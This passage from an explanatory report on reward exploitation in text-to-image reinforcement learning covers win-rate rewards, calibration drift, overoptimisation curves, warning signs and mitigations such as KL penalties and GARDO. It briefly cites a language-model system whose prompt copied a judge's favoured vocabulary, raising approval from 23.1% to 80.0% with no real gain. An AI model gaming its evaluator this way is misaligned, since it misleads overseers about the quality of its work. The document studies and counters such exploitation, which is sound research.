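GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would any other reward. Four images ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, even if the differences between the images are tiny. Win rates therefore still amplify tiny gaps, contrary to the argument that they avoid this by spreading out between 0 and 1.

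Win rates limit the influence of extreme scores. With scores of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 4, the best image has an advantage of 1.73 when the reward is its score and 1.34 when the reward is its win rate. Once an image wins every comparison, raising its score further does not increase its reward. Each win rate also averages several comparisons, which reduces random error.

Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates to separate the effect of win rates from the effect of the new judge. The first two benchmarks below test faithfulness to the prompt, and the last two columns show average scores from reward models that none of the runs trained on.

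| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

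Switching to win rates with the same scores added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and the new judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured gain in faithfulness came with the new judge. Win rates alone may have done more to reduce exploitation, since the example images drift much less toward darkness. The benchmarks do not measure that drift. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are poor proxies for it, because both rose for the HPSv2-trained generator even though its images were oversaturated.

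Pref-GRPO also remained effective when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random, scoring 67.9 on UniGenBench. However, random reversals are the mildest kind of error, and a judge that consistently favours dark images would still train the generator to make them.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons. A group of G images needs G(G − 1)/2, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. In a timing test on eight GPUs, four of them serving the reward model, computing the reward for groups of 8 took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and for groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) compares every image with a single anchor image, so a group of 8 needs only 7 comparisons. The result depends heavily on the anchor. If the anchor is much better than the rest, every other image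 loses and their differences are hard to see.

A developer with a calibrated reward could instead score each image by its average predicted probability of beating the other images in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the reward scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best image would be 0.355 above the group average. If they were 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, it would be only 0.005 above. Near-ties would have almost no influence, but the method would depend on the reward staying calibrated during training.

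### Disagreement among people and gaps in the model's knowledge

A predicted preference of 50% can have two causes. People may be evenly split (*aleatoric* uncertainty), for example between a fashion photograph and a minimalist drawing, and more data would only confirm the split. Or the model may have little basis for a prediction (*epistemic* uncertainty) because the images are unlike anything in its training data, in which case more data would help.

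Training several reward models makes it possible to separate them. Let p be each model's predicted probability that a person chooses image A. Then

total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If two models both predict 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement among people. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but the terms are now 0.16 and 0.09. Most of the uncertainty comes from the models.

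| Method | What it estimates | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated preference probability | Disagreement among people | A value near 50% means that people are split |
| Mean and spread for each score, as in HPSv3 | Disagreement and rating errors | A wide spread moves predictions towards 50% |
| A probability for each rating | Mainly disagreement | Two peaks can show that raters fall into two camps |
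| Ensemble | Lack of knowledge | Several output layers or LoRA adapters score the same image, and the spread of their scores is the estimate |
| Dropout | Lack of knowledge | The model scores an image several times with random parts of the network switched off |
| Bayesian output layer | Lack of knowledge | The estimate grows when an image has features that varied little among the training pairs |

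*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate uncertainty in language reward models: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian output layer. Each method gives a score and a range around it, and a comparison of two responses counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. No method was consistently best. The starting network mattered more than the method, especially for methods that leave the network frozen, which did much better when it was already a reward model. The study did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which method best prevents exploitation of the reward model.

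Kim and colleagues estimate confidence in another way, by checking whether an image also scores highly for wrong prompts. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". The adjusted reward is

exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) / [exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) + sum over wrong prompts of exp(r(x, cⱼ)/τ)]

where c₀ is the real prompt and τ is a temperature. If "three dogs" scores almost as high as "two dogs", the adjusted reward falls. On 27,500 images that people had labelled as good or bad matches, this raised PickScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780. Combining it with ImageReward and a penalty for disagreement between the two raised the figure to 0.822, so most of the improvement came from using two rewards. The adjusted value looks like a probability, but Kim and colleagues did not measure its calibration error.

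Developers can use uncertainty estimates to decide which images need more human ratings and to guide training. *Ctrl-U* (2024), for example, gives uncertain rewards less weight when training generators that follow a visual condition. None of these methods detects a bias that all the raters share. If the raters all favour attractive faces, five reward models trained on their ratings will too, and their agreement will produce a low uncertainty estimate.

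### Why calibration can fail during training

A temperature fitted to the base model's images may no longer hold after training. Suppose saturation varies little among those images, so that a score gap of 2 mostly reflects a real difference in quality, and 73% of people choose the higher-scoring image. Training then teaches the generator to add saturation, which raises the score by 2 without improving the picture. The gap between the new and old images is again 2, but people are evenly split or prefer the old image.

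*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists this drift as an open problem for language reward models, because training changes the distribution of scores and invalidates corrections fitted earlier. Dogah cites research on classifiers that found calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data even when some of the accuracy remains. Stable preference accuracy during training therefore doesn't prove that score gaps still mean the same thing.

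Best-of-n selection is less risky because the base model stays the same. A given score gap should still mean about the same thing if the calibration pairs included gaps that large.

During training, the developer can repeat the check at several checkpoints with fresh human judgements. Some pairs should contain two images from the current generator, since GRPO compares these, and others should contain one image from the current generator and one from the base model. If people choose the higher-scoring image in about 60% of 400 judgements from different prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5 points. If the best temperature rises from one checkpoint to the next, the same score gap corresponds to a weaker preference at the later checkpoint. If people choose the higher-scoring image half the time or less, no temperature can fix the reward, because it no longer ranks those images correctly.

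## How exploitation shows while the score rises

The training score keeps rising during reward exploitation, so a developer can detect the problem only from other evidence, such as independent scores and visible faults in the images. Typically the intended property improves early in training, peaks and then declines, while the proxy reward climbs throughout. Researchers call the period of decline *overoptimisation*.

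### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because enough human judgements would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

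They related the gold score to d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. At the start d is 0, and it grows as training changes the model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is a − b − b·log d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = exp(1) ≈ 2.72.

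| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping anywhere between d = 2 and d = 4 keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain. Beyond d = 7.39 the model is worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

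Best-of-n selection follows a different formula, R(d) = d·(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

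Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and have equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A decline in the true reward therefore suggests that the proxy's errors are larger or more consistent on the outputs that training favours, as when a reward model overrates saturated images.

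### How much optimisation the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is the smaller term, further optimisation can still help. Once K exceeds log M, it adds risk without adding much benefit, so the allowed divergence should grow in line with log M. Under this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

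Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

Both sets of experiments used language models, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one. In each set, the same gold model labelled the data and judged the results, so neither can show the effect of rater bias.

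Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026), for example, a verifier selected generated images for faithfulness to the prompt. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward stayed level or rose slightly, and diversity fell by 1 to 5%. Such selection leaves the generator unchanged, so it is a milder test than training.

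### Tests on image generators

Nobody appears to have fitted Gao's formulas to an image generator with human ratings as the measure of true quality. Existing tests cover parts of the curve. Kim and colleagues selected the best of 16, 64 and 256 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. With BLIP-2 as the reward, the selected images got worse as the number of candidates grew. Other rewards generally did better, though some images selected with CLIP became less realistic. The evidence is a set of sample images, without a measured curve.

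Kim and colleagues also asked people to compare trained generators. Reinforcement learning with their adjusted reward greatly improved faithfulness to the prompt but somewhat reduced image quality. They suspect that quality fell because the annotators whose labels they used to tune the reward had judged mainly faithfulness.

Later work usually checks for exploitation with other reward models instead of people. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) measured how well gains on the training reward carried over to other rewards. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score and tracked several other metrics as that score rose. Its method did well on those metrics while the aesthetic score was below 7, but slightly less well late in training. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) plotted proxy and "gold" curves for two newer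 generators. Its gold score was an average of learned rewards, so it can reveal a conflict between rewards but not a fault they all share.

### Four rewards on one generator

The most detailed comparison of warning signs comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small version of the generator in Tong's best-of-n experiments, with four different rewards:

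- HPS, a preference reward
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 for the run with HPS alone because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. They tracked eight scores, including DeQA for image quality, and examined the images themselves.

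| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, ORM | Striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, with less accurate objects and positions |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | As for the detector |
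| HPS and detector | Steadier, moderate gains | No clear collapse | Oversaturated colours remained |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four. This is a warning sign, because a real improvement in overall quality should raise at least some of the general scores not used in training. Adding the detector to HPS reduced the conflict between scores but not the colour saturation, probably because HPS rewards vivid colour and the detector does not penalise it.

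Structural faults appeared under every reward. Examples include warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that generators exploit a shared gap in the rewards, but their measurements show only that no reward meaningfully reduced the faults during training. Training may not have caused the faults, since a small generator makes many such errors to begin with.

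### Can rewards detect structural faults?

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with human labels. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible structural faults. A reward received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie, and 0 for scoring the flawed image higher.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
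|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score and MANIQA did slightly worse. Two images generated from the same prompt can differ in more than their faults, so perhaps the flawed images were often more colourful or detailed.

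The detector and ORM also have low accuracy because they tied on more than 70% of the pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three-quarters of the time. In GRPO, two images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so these rewards mostly don't train the generator to avoid structural faults. HPS never ties, but for structural faults the difference between its scores is close to random.

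Ties are also common when a general vision-language model grades images on a short scale. In *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), such a model scored many candidate images for each prompt, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. Candidates tied for the top score on more than 80% of prompts, and at least 20 candidates shared it on about 30% of prompts.

### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

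score = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

The search changes only the instruction given to the vision-language model, whose weights stay fixed. It starts with a short question about unrealistic artifacts. Each round collects labelled images that the current instructions misclassify, uses those errors to write revised instructions, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. One resulting instruction mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

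The search needed only about 200 labelled images, so a developer could repeat it for the faults of a particular generator. If any of those images were also in the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is somewhat too high. The published instruction also leaves out the image's prompt, so the model lacks the information to distinguish a melting clock that was requested from one that is a fault.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a question-answering model. They evaluated the generators on the WISE benchmark, whose prompts need world knowledge. GPT-4o grades each image, and the total score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. The table also includes runs on the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

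| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 rewards | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised the total score in all ten comparisons, and most of the gain came from realism. Adding it to the 1B model's HPS training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. The same addition raised the score on EvalAlign, a separate benchmark that checks for implausible content, from 0.757 to 0.930.

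These benchmarks also rely on vision-language models, which may miss some of the same faults that ArtifactReward misses. ArtifactReward is itself a proxy, so a long enough training run could make artifacts undetectable to its judge without removing them.

### When is it fair to call the result exploitation?

Every 1B generator that Hong and colleagues trained with a reward beat the base model on WISE. Realism rose in every case, even when HPS was the only reward. If WISE measured the true reward, these runs would not meet Laidlaw's test, which requires the trained generator to do worse than the reference model.

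Whether this training counts as exploitation depends on what the reward was meant to improve. If the goal was to avoid implausible content, EvalAlign is the more relevant benchmark. The 1B base model scored 0.764 on it before this training, 0.757 after training with HPS, and 0.756 after training with ORM. The reward rose while plausibility stayed about the same, which is exploitation in the broad sense. If the goal was to improve the mix that WISE measures, the same training succeeded.

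Wahi distinguishes overoptimisation, where task quality falls as the proxy rises, from cases where a system exploits the proxy while quality stays flat. In Wahi's example from a language-model system, a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

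A generator can also be past its peak and still better than the base model. At d = 6 in the worked example, the gain is 0.62, less than half the maximum. A developer who compared only this checkpoint with the base model would count the run as a success and miss the better, earlier checkpoint. Detecting the loss requires independent scores from several checkpoints.

The 7B results are stronger evidence of exploitation. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with HPS lowered the WISE total from 0.469 to 0.451. The aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The trained model also scored below its base model on a second benchmark. The 1B model started from a much lower level, so even a flawed reward may have had more room to improve it.

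Some definitions of reward hacking require human evidence. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse or to show undesirable patterns. A report of exploitation is therefore clearest when it names the property judged, who or what judged it, and the earlier checkpoint used for comparison.

### The same reward can suit one generator and spoil another

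The visible signs of exploitation depend on the base model's existing style as well as on the reward. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (*Follow-Your-Preference*, 2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each masked image, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. They did this with nine reward models and two generators.

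HPSv2 pushed the results towards bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore pushed them towards dim light, simple composition and muted colour. BrushNet already made vibrant images, and training with HPSv2 made them too bright, intricate and colourful. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer images, which the same reward improved. GPT-4's scores on BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark, fit this description:

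| Basis for choosing training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank across reward models | 82.2 | 84.6 |

HPSv2 was the better reward for FLUX.1 Fill, and PickScore was better for BrushNet. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, given that even random pairs moved its score by 0.4. Averaging the rankings did nearly as well as the better single reward for both generators, probably because some of the opposing biases cancelled out.

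When Shen and colleagues used more candidates or more training data with HPSv2, the aesthetic score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all rose, but GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. A developer who monitored only reward models would have missed this decline. They suggest that the rewards share some biases, but acknowledge that GPT-4 may not be an ideal judge.

These colour biases also occur outside inpainting. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run on FLUX.1-dev ended in oversaturated images, and *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the known effects of optimising PickScore or HPS. Developers can easily compute brightness, saturation and sharpness from the pixels, without another learned model, to track these changes.

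### Losses that an average hides

An average over all test prompts can rise while the generator gets much worse at some of them. In this made-up example, people judge whether the images for 1,000 prompts are acceptable before and after training.

| Prompt group | Prompts | Change in proxy reward | Acceptable before | Acceptable after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 700 | +0.9 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
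| Portraits | 150 | +1.1 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Counts and positions | 100 | +0.6 | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Rendered text | 50 | +0.7 | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | +0.9 | 58% | 64% | +6 |

The proxy reward rises in every group, and the overall share of acceptable images rises by 6 percentage points. But only 10 of the 50 text prompts produce an acceptable image, down from 20.

How much this matters depends on the mix of prompts. For a poster-design tool where 50% of prompts ask for text in the image, 20% for counts and positions, 20% for ordinary scenes and 10% for portraits, the same generator would be 9.6 points worse than before.

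Small groups also need more data than they usually get. With one image for each of 50 text prompts, the 20-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±17 points, so a 10-point fall could easily be missed. A developer who cares about a group should test it on a few hundred prompts, even if users rarely send them, then reweight the groups to estimate the overall effect.

Averaging over properties also hides losses in individual ones. A developer who looked only at the aesthetic score of Hong's 7B generator would have seen a clear gain from HPS, and the weighted WISE total fell by less than 2 points out of 100. Only the separate scores show that realism fell by more than 7 points.

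### Warning signs to check at each checkpoint

The easiest way to spot these changes is to generate images at every checkpoint from the same prompts and starting noise, and view them beside the base model's. Sorting the failures by type shows what the reward is missing, as Ban and colleagues did with 205 cases from their FLUX.2 training. Video needs further checks because a generator can also exploit a reward through motion.

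| Warning sign | How to check | Where it appeared | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation or brightness | Compute average saturation, brightness and sharpness, and compare them with the base model's | Janus-Pro and BrushNet trained with HPS | The prompts ask for vivid colours |
| Garbled text | Run a text reader on prompts with quoted words, and measure how much of the image the lettering covers | BAGEL scored far lower on text with ImageReward than with QwenVQAScore; in *GRPO-Guard*, lettering spread across the image under a text reward | The text reader cannot read decorative lettering |
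| Duplicated or merged parts | Have people check hands, limbs and object outlines in about 100 images | Janus-Pro under all four of Hong and colleagues' rewards | The base model makes the same errors equally often |
| Style drift | Use prompts for sketches, flat logos and paintings, and ask people to name the style of each result | A generator trained with HPSv3 made a photorealistic portrait when the prompt asked for a flat logo | The base model already ignores the requested style |
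| Sameness | Measure the similarity of images made from one prompt with different starting noise | Simpler, less varied scenes with the detector and ORM; nearly identical faces under PickScore in *GRPO-Guard* | The prompt is so specific that little can vary |
| Falling scores on other metrics | Track several rewards with different training data, separately for each prompt group | Detector and ORM scores fell while HPS rose | The developer has knowingly accepted a trade-off, or the other metric is wrong about the new images |

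## Ways to limit exploitation during training

The best way to limit reward exploitation depends on its cause. Training may lead the generator to produce images unlike any the reward model was trained on, or the reward model may score a few images in each batch very inaccurately. The optimiser may also change the generator more than its settings suggest. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing, in which case the developer needs a better reward more than a safer training method.

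### A penalty for leaving the base model

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. It rests on the assumption that a reward is most reliable on the kinds of images the base model already makes. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the best possible generator for a given prompt is

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where p_ref(x) is the base model's probability of making image x, R(x) is the proxy reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two images, Z cancels:

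p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)]·exp[(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) / β]

Suppose x₁ scores 0.1 higher than x₂. The table shows how many times as likely x₁ is as x₂ after training.

| β | Base model makes both equally often | Base model makes x₁ 1,000 times less often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 22 |

With the penalty weight β at 0.04, a bizarre image that the reward overrates stays rare because the base model almost never makes it. An excellent image that the base model almost never makes also stays rare, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the two. When the base model makes two images equally often, only the reward determines which becomes more common. The penalty therefore offers little protection against a reward bias among ordinary images, such as a preference for attractive faces.

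A value of β that suits one reward may not suit another, because only the ratio R/β matters. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation σ within each group, which has the same effect as replacing β with σβ, so the penalty is weaker relative to the original reward when the scores in a group are close together.

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained the generator on three rewards, with and without the penalty, and used other learned scores to judge its images for DrawBench, a set of varied general prompts.

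| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | Aesthetic | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval (base 0.63) | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Rendered text (base 0.59) | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
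| Rendered text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore (base 21.72) | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

On the two verifiable rewards, the penalty kept image quality close to the base model's and barely lowered the training score. Liu and colleagues concluded that there was "very little reward hacking". They also found that, with longer training, the penalised generator matched the unpenalised one's high score and kept its image quality, so the penalty does more than stopping training early would.

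The PickScore runs show why these averages are not enough. Without the penalty, every quality score rose, but the images converged on a single style and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this collapse, but Liu and colleagues still saw occasional exploitation on certain prompts.

The GARDO paper argues against applying the penalty to every image. As the generator improves, it moves further from the base model, so the penalty grows until it dominates the updates. In the paper's GenEval runs, the generator scored 0.81 after 2,000 steps with the penalty weight β at 0.01, and 0.94 with no penalty. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who accepted that training with the penalty takes longer.

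The second objection is that the penalty stops the generator from learning to do anything the base model cannot. He et al. tested this by training the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asking it for ten.

| Generator | Accuracy on one to nine objects | Accuracy on ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
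| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

A strong penalty held back the new skill, but a mild one barely affected it. The evidence that penalties slow learning is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent discoveries.

Finding a good β takes trial and error. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that too large a value restricts learning and too small a value fails to prevent exploitation. In its runs on Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with ordinary Flow-GRPO but only to 21.84 with the penalty. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the penalty barely reduced PickScore, perhaps because they tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, or because they trained for longer.

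### A penalty only where rewards disagree

GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only a few images. He and colleagues reason that an image needs restraint only if its proxy reward is spuriously high, and they look for such images by comparing the proxy with other reward models. For each image they calculate

U(x) = w_proxy(x) − average of w_aux(x) over the auxiliary rewards

where w is the image's win rate, the share of other images in the batch that it outscores. Using win rates avoids having to put differently scaled rewards on one scale. The auxiliary rewards are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which do not contribute to the training reward.

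Suppose that in a text-rendering run, one image beats 95% of the batch on the text score but only 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward. Its U is the text win rate minus the average of the other two, or 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image with win rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 on the same scores has U = 0.10. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U, so the first image would probably receive it and the second would not. The 10% share changes slowly during training, growing by a tenth of its value when average U exceeds its highest level in the previous 20 epochs and shrinking by a tenth when average U drops below its lowest level in that period.

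He et al. call U uncertainty, but the three rewards measure different properties and may disagree even when each is accurate. A perfectly lettered sign on a bare grey wall would score well on text and badly on appearance. If the prompt asked for that image, the gate would restrain a good result.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after at most 100 gradient steps, so that the penalty does not keep growing. To encourage variety, it takes each image with a positive advantage, finds the most similar image in the group using features from the vision network DINOv3, and multiplies the advantage by the distance between the two. An advantage of 1.34 becomes 0.40 if the distance is 0.3, but only 0.07 if the image has a near-copy at a distance of 0.05. Negative advantages are left unchanged so that bad images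 are not rewarded for being unusual.

The table gives results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are the more informative checks. He and colleagues also list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise.

| Training on GenEval | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
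| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by σ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as unpenalised GRPO and avoided most of its drop in HPSv3 score, but still ended below the base model on HPSv3. The selective penalty and the moving reference recovered a little over half of the drop, and the diversity term recovered part of the rest. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 above the base model's level, but with a much lower GenEval score. A fairer test would have continued that run until GenEval reached 0.95.

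He and colleagues came closer to such a test with DiffusionNFT. With an ordinary penalty, the generator reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. With GARDO, it reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. Diversity was 14.57 with GARDO and 13.70 with the ordinary penalty, both far below the base model's 21.84.

The moving reference adds a risk because nothing limits the total distance from the original model. In the text-rendering run, GARDO's text score rose from 0.92 at step 600 to 0.96 at step 1,400, while HPSv3 fell slightly, from 9.75 to 9.51, as did GenEval accuracy, from 0.65 to 0.60. A developer who uses GARDO should keep comparing checkpoints with the original model.

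The method also depends on at least one auxiliary reward detecting the fault. If the rewards all miss it, their scores will agree and the image will escape the penalty. For example, an image of a warped tennis racket with win rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 has U = 0.05 and is not penalized. This case is realistic because neither auxiliary reward was reliable on Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and flawed images.

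The approach adds little computation for images because both auxiliary models are lightweight. He et al. consider it an open question whether it can scale to video, where reward models require more computation.

### Faults in the optimiser

Some of the damage may come from the training algorithm. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues argue that the clip in Flow-GRPO does not work as intended. It is supposed to stop an update once the new generator makes a good image's denoising step much more likely than the old one did, or a bad image's step much less likely. The two limits on the ratio of new to old likelihood are equally far from 1, so they restrain both kinds of update equally only if the ratios are centred on 1.

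For image generators they are not. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise to a predicted result. Let s be the distance between the old and new generators' predictions, measured in units of that noise. For steps sampled from the old generator, the probability ratio ρ follows

log ρ = −s²/2 + s·z

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The term −s²/2 pulls the ratios down. At s = 0.1 about 48% of them exceed 1, at s = 2 about 16%, and at s = 4 only about 2%. An image contains thousands of numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large s.

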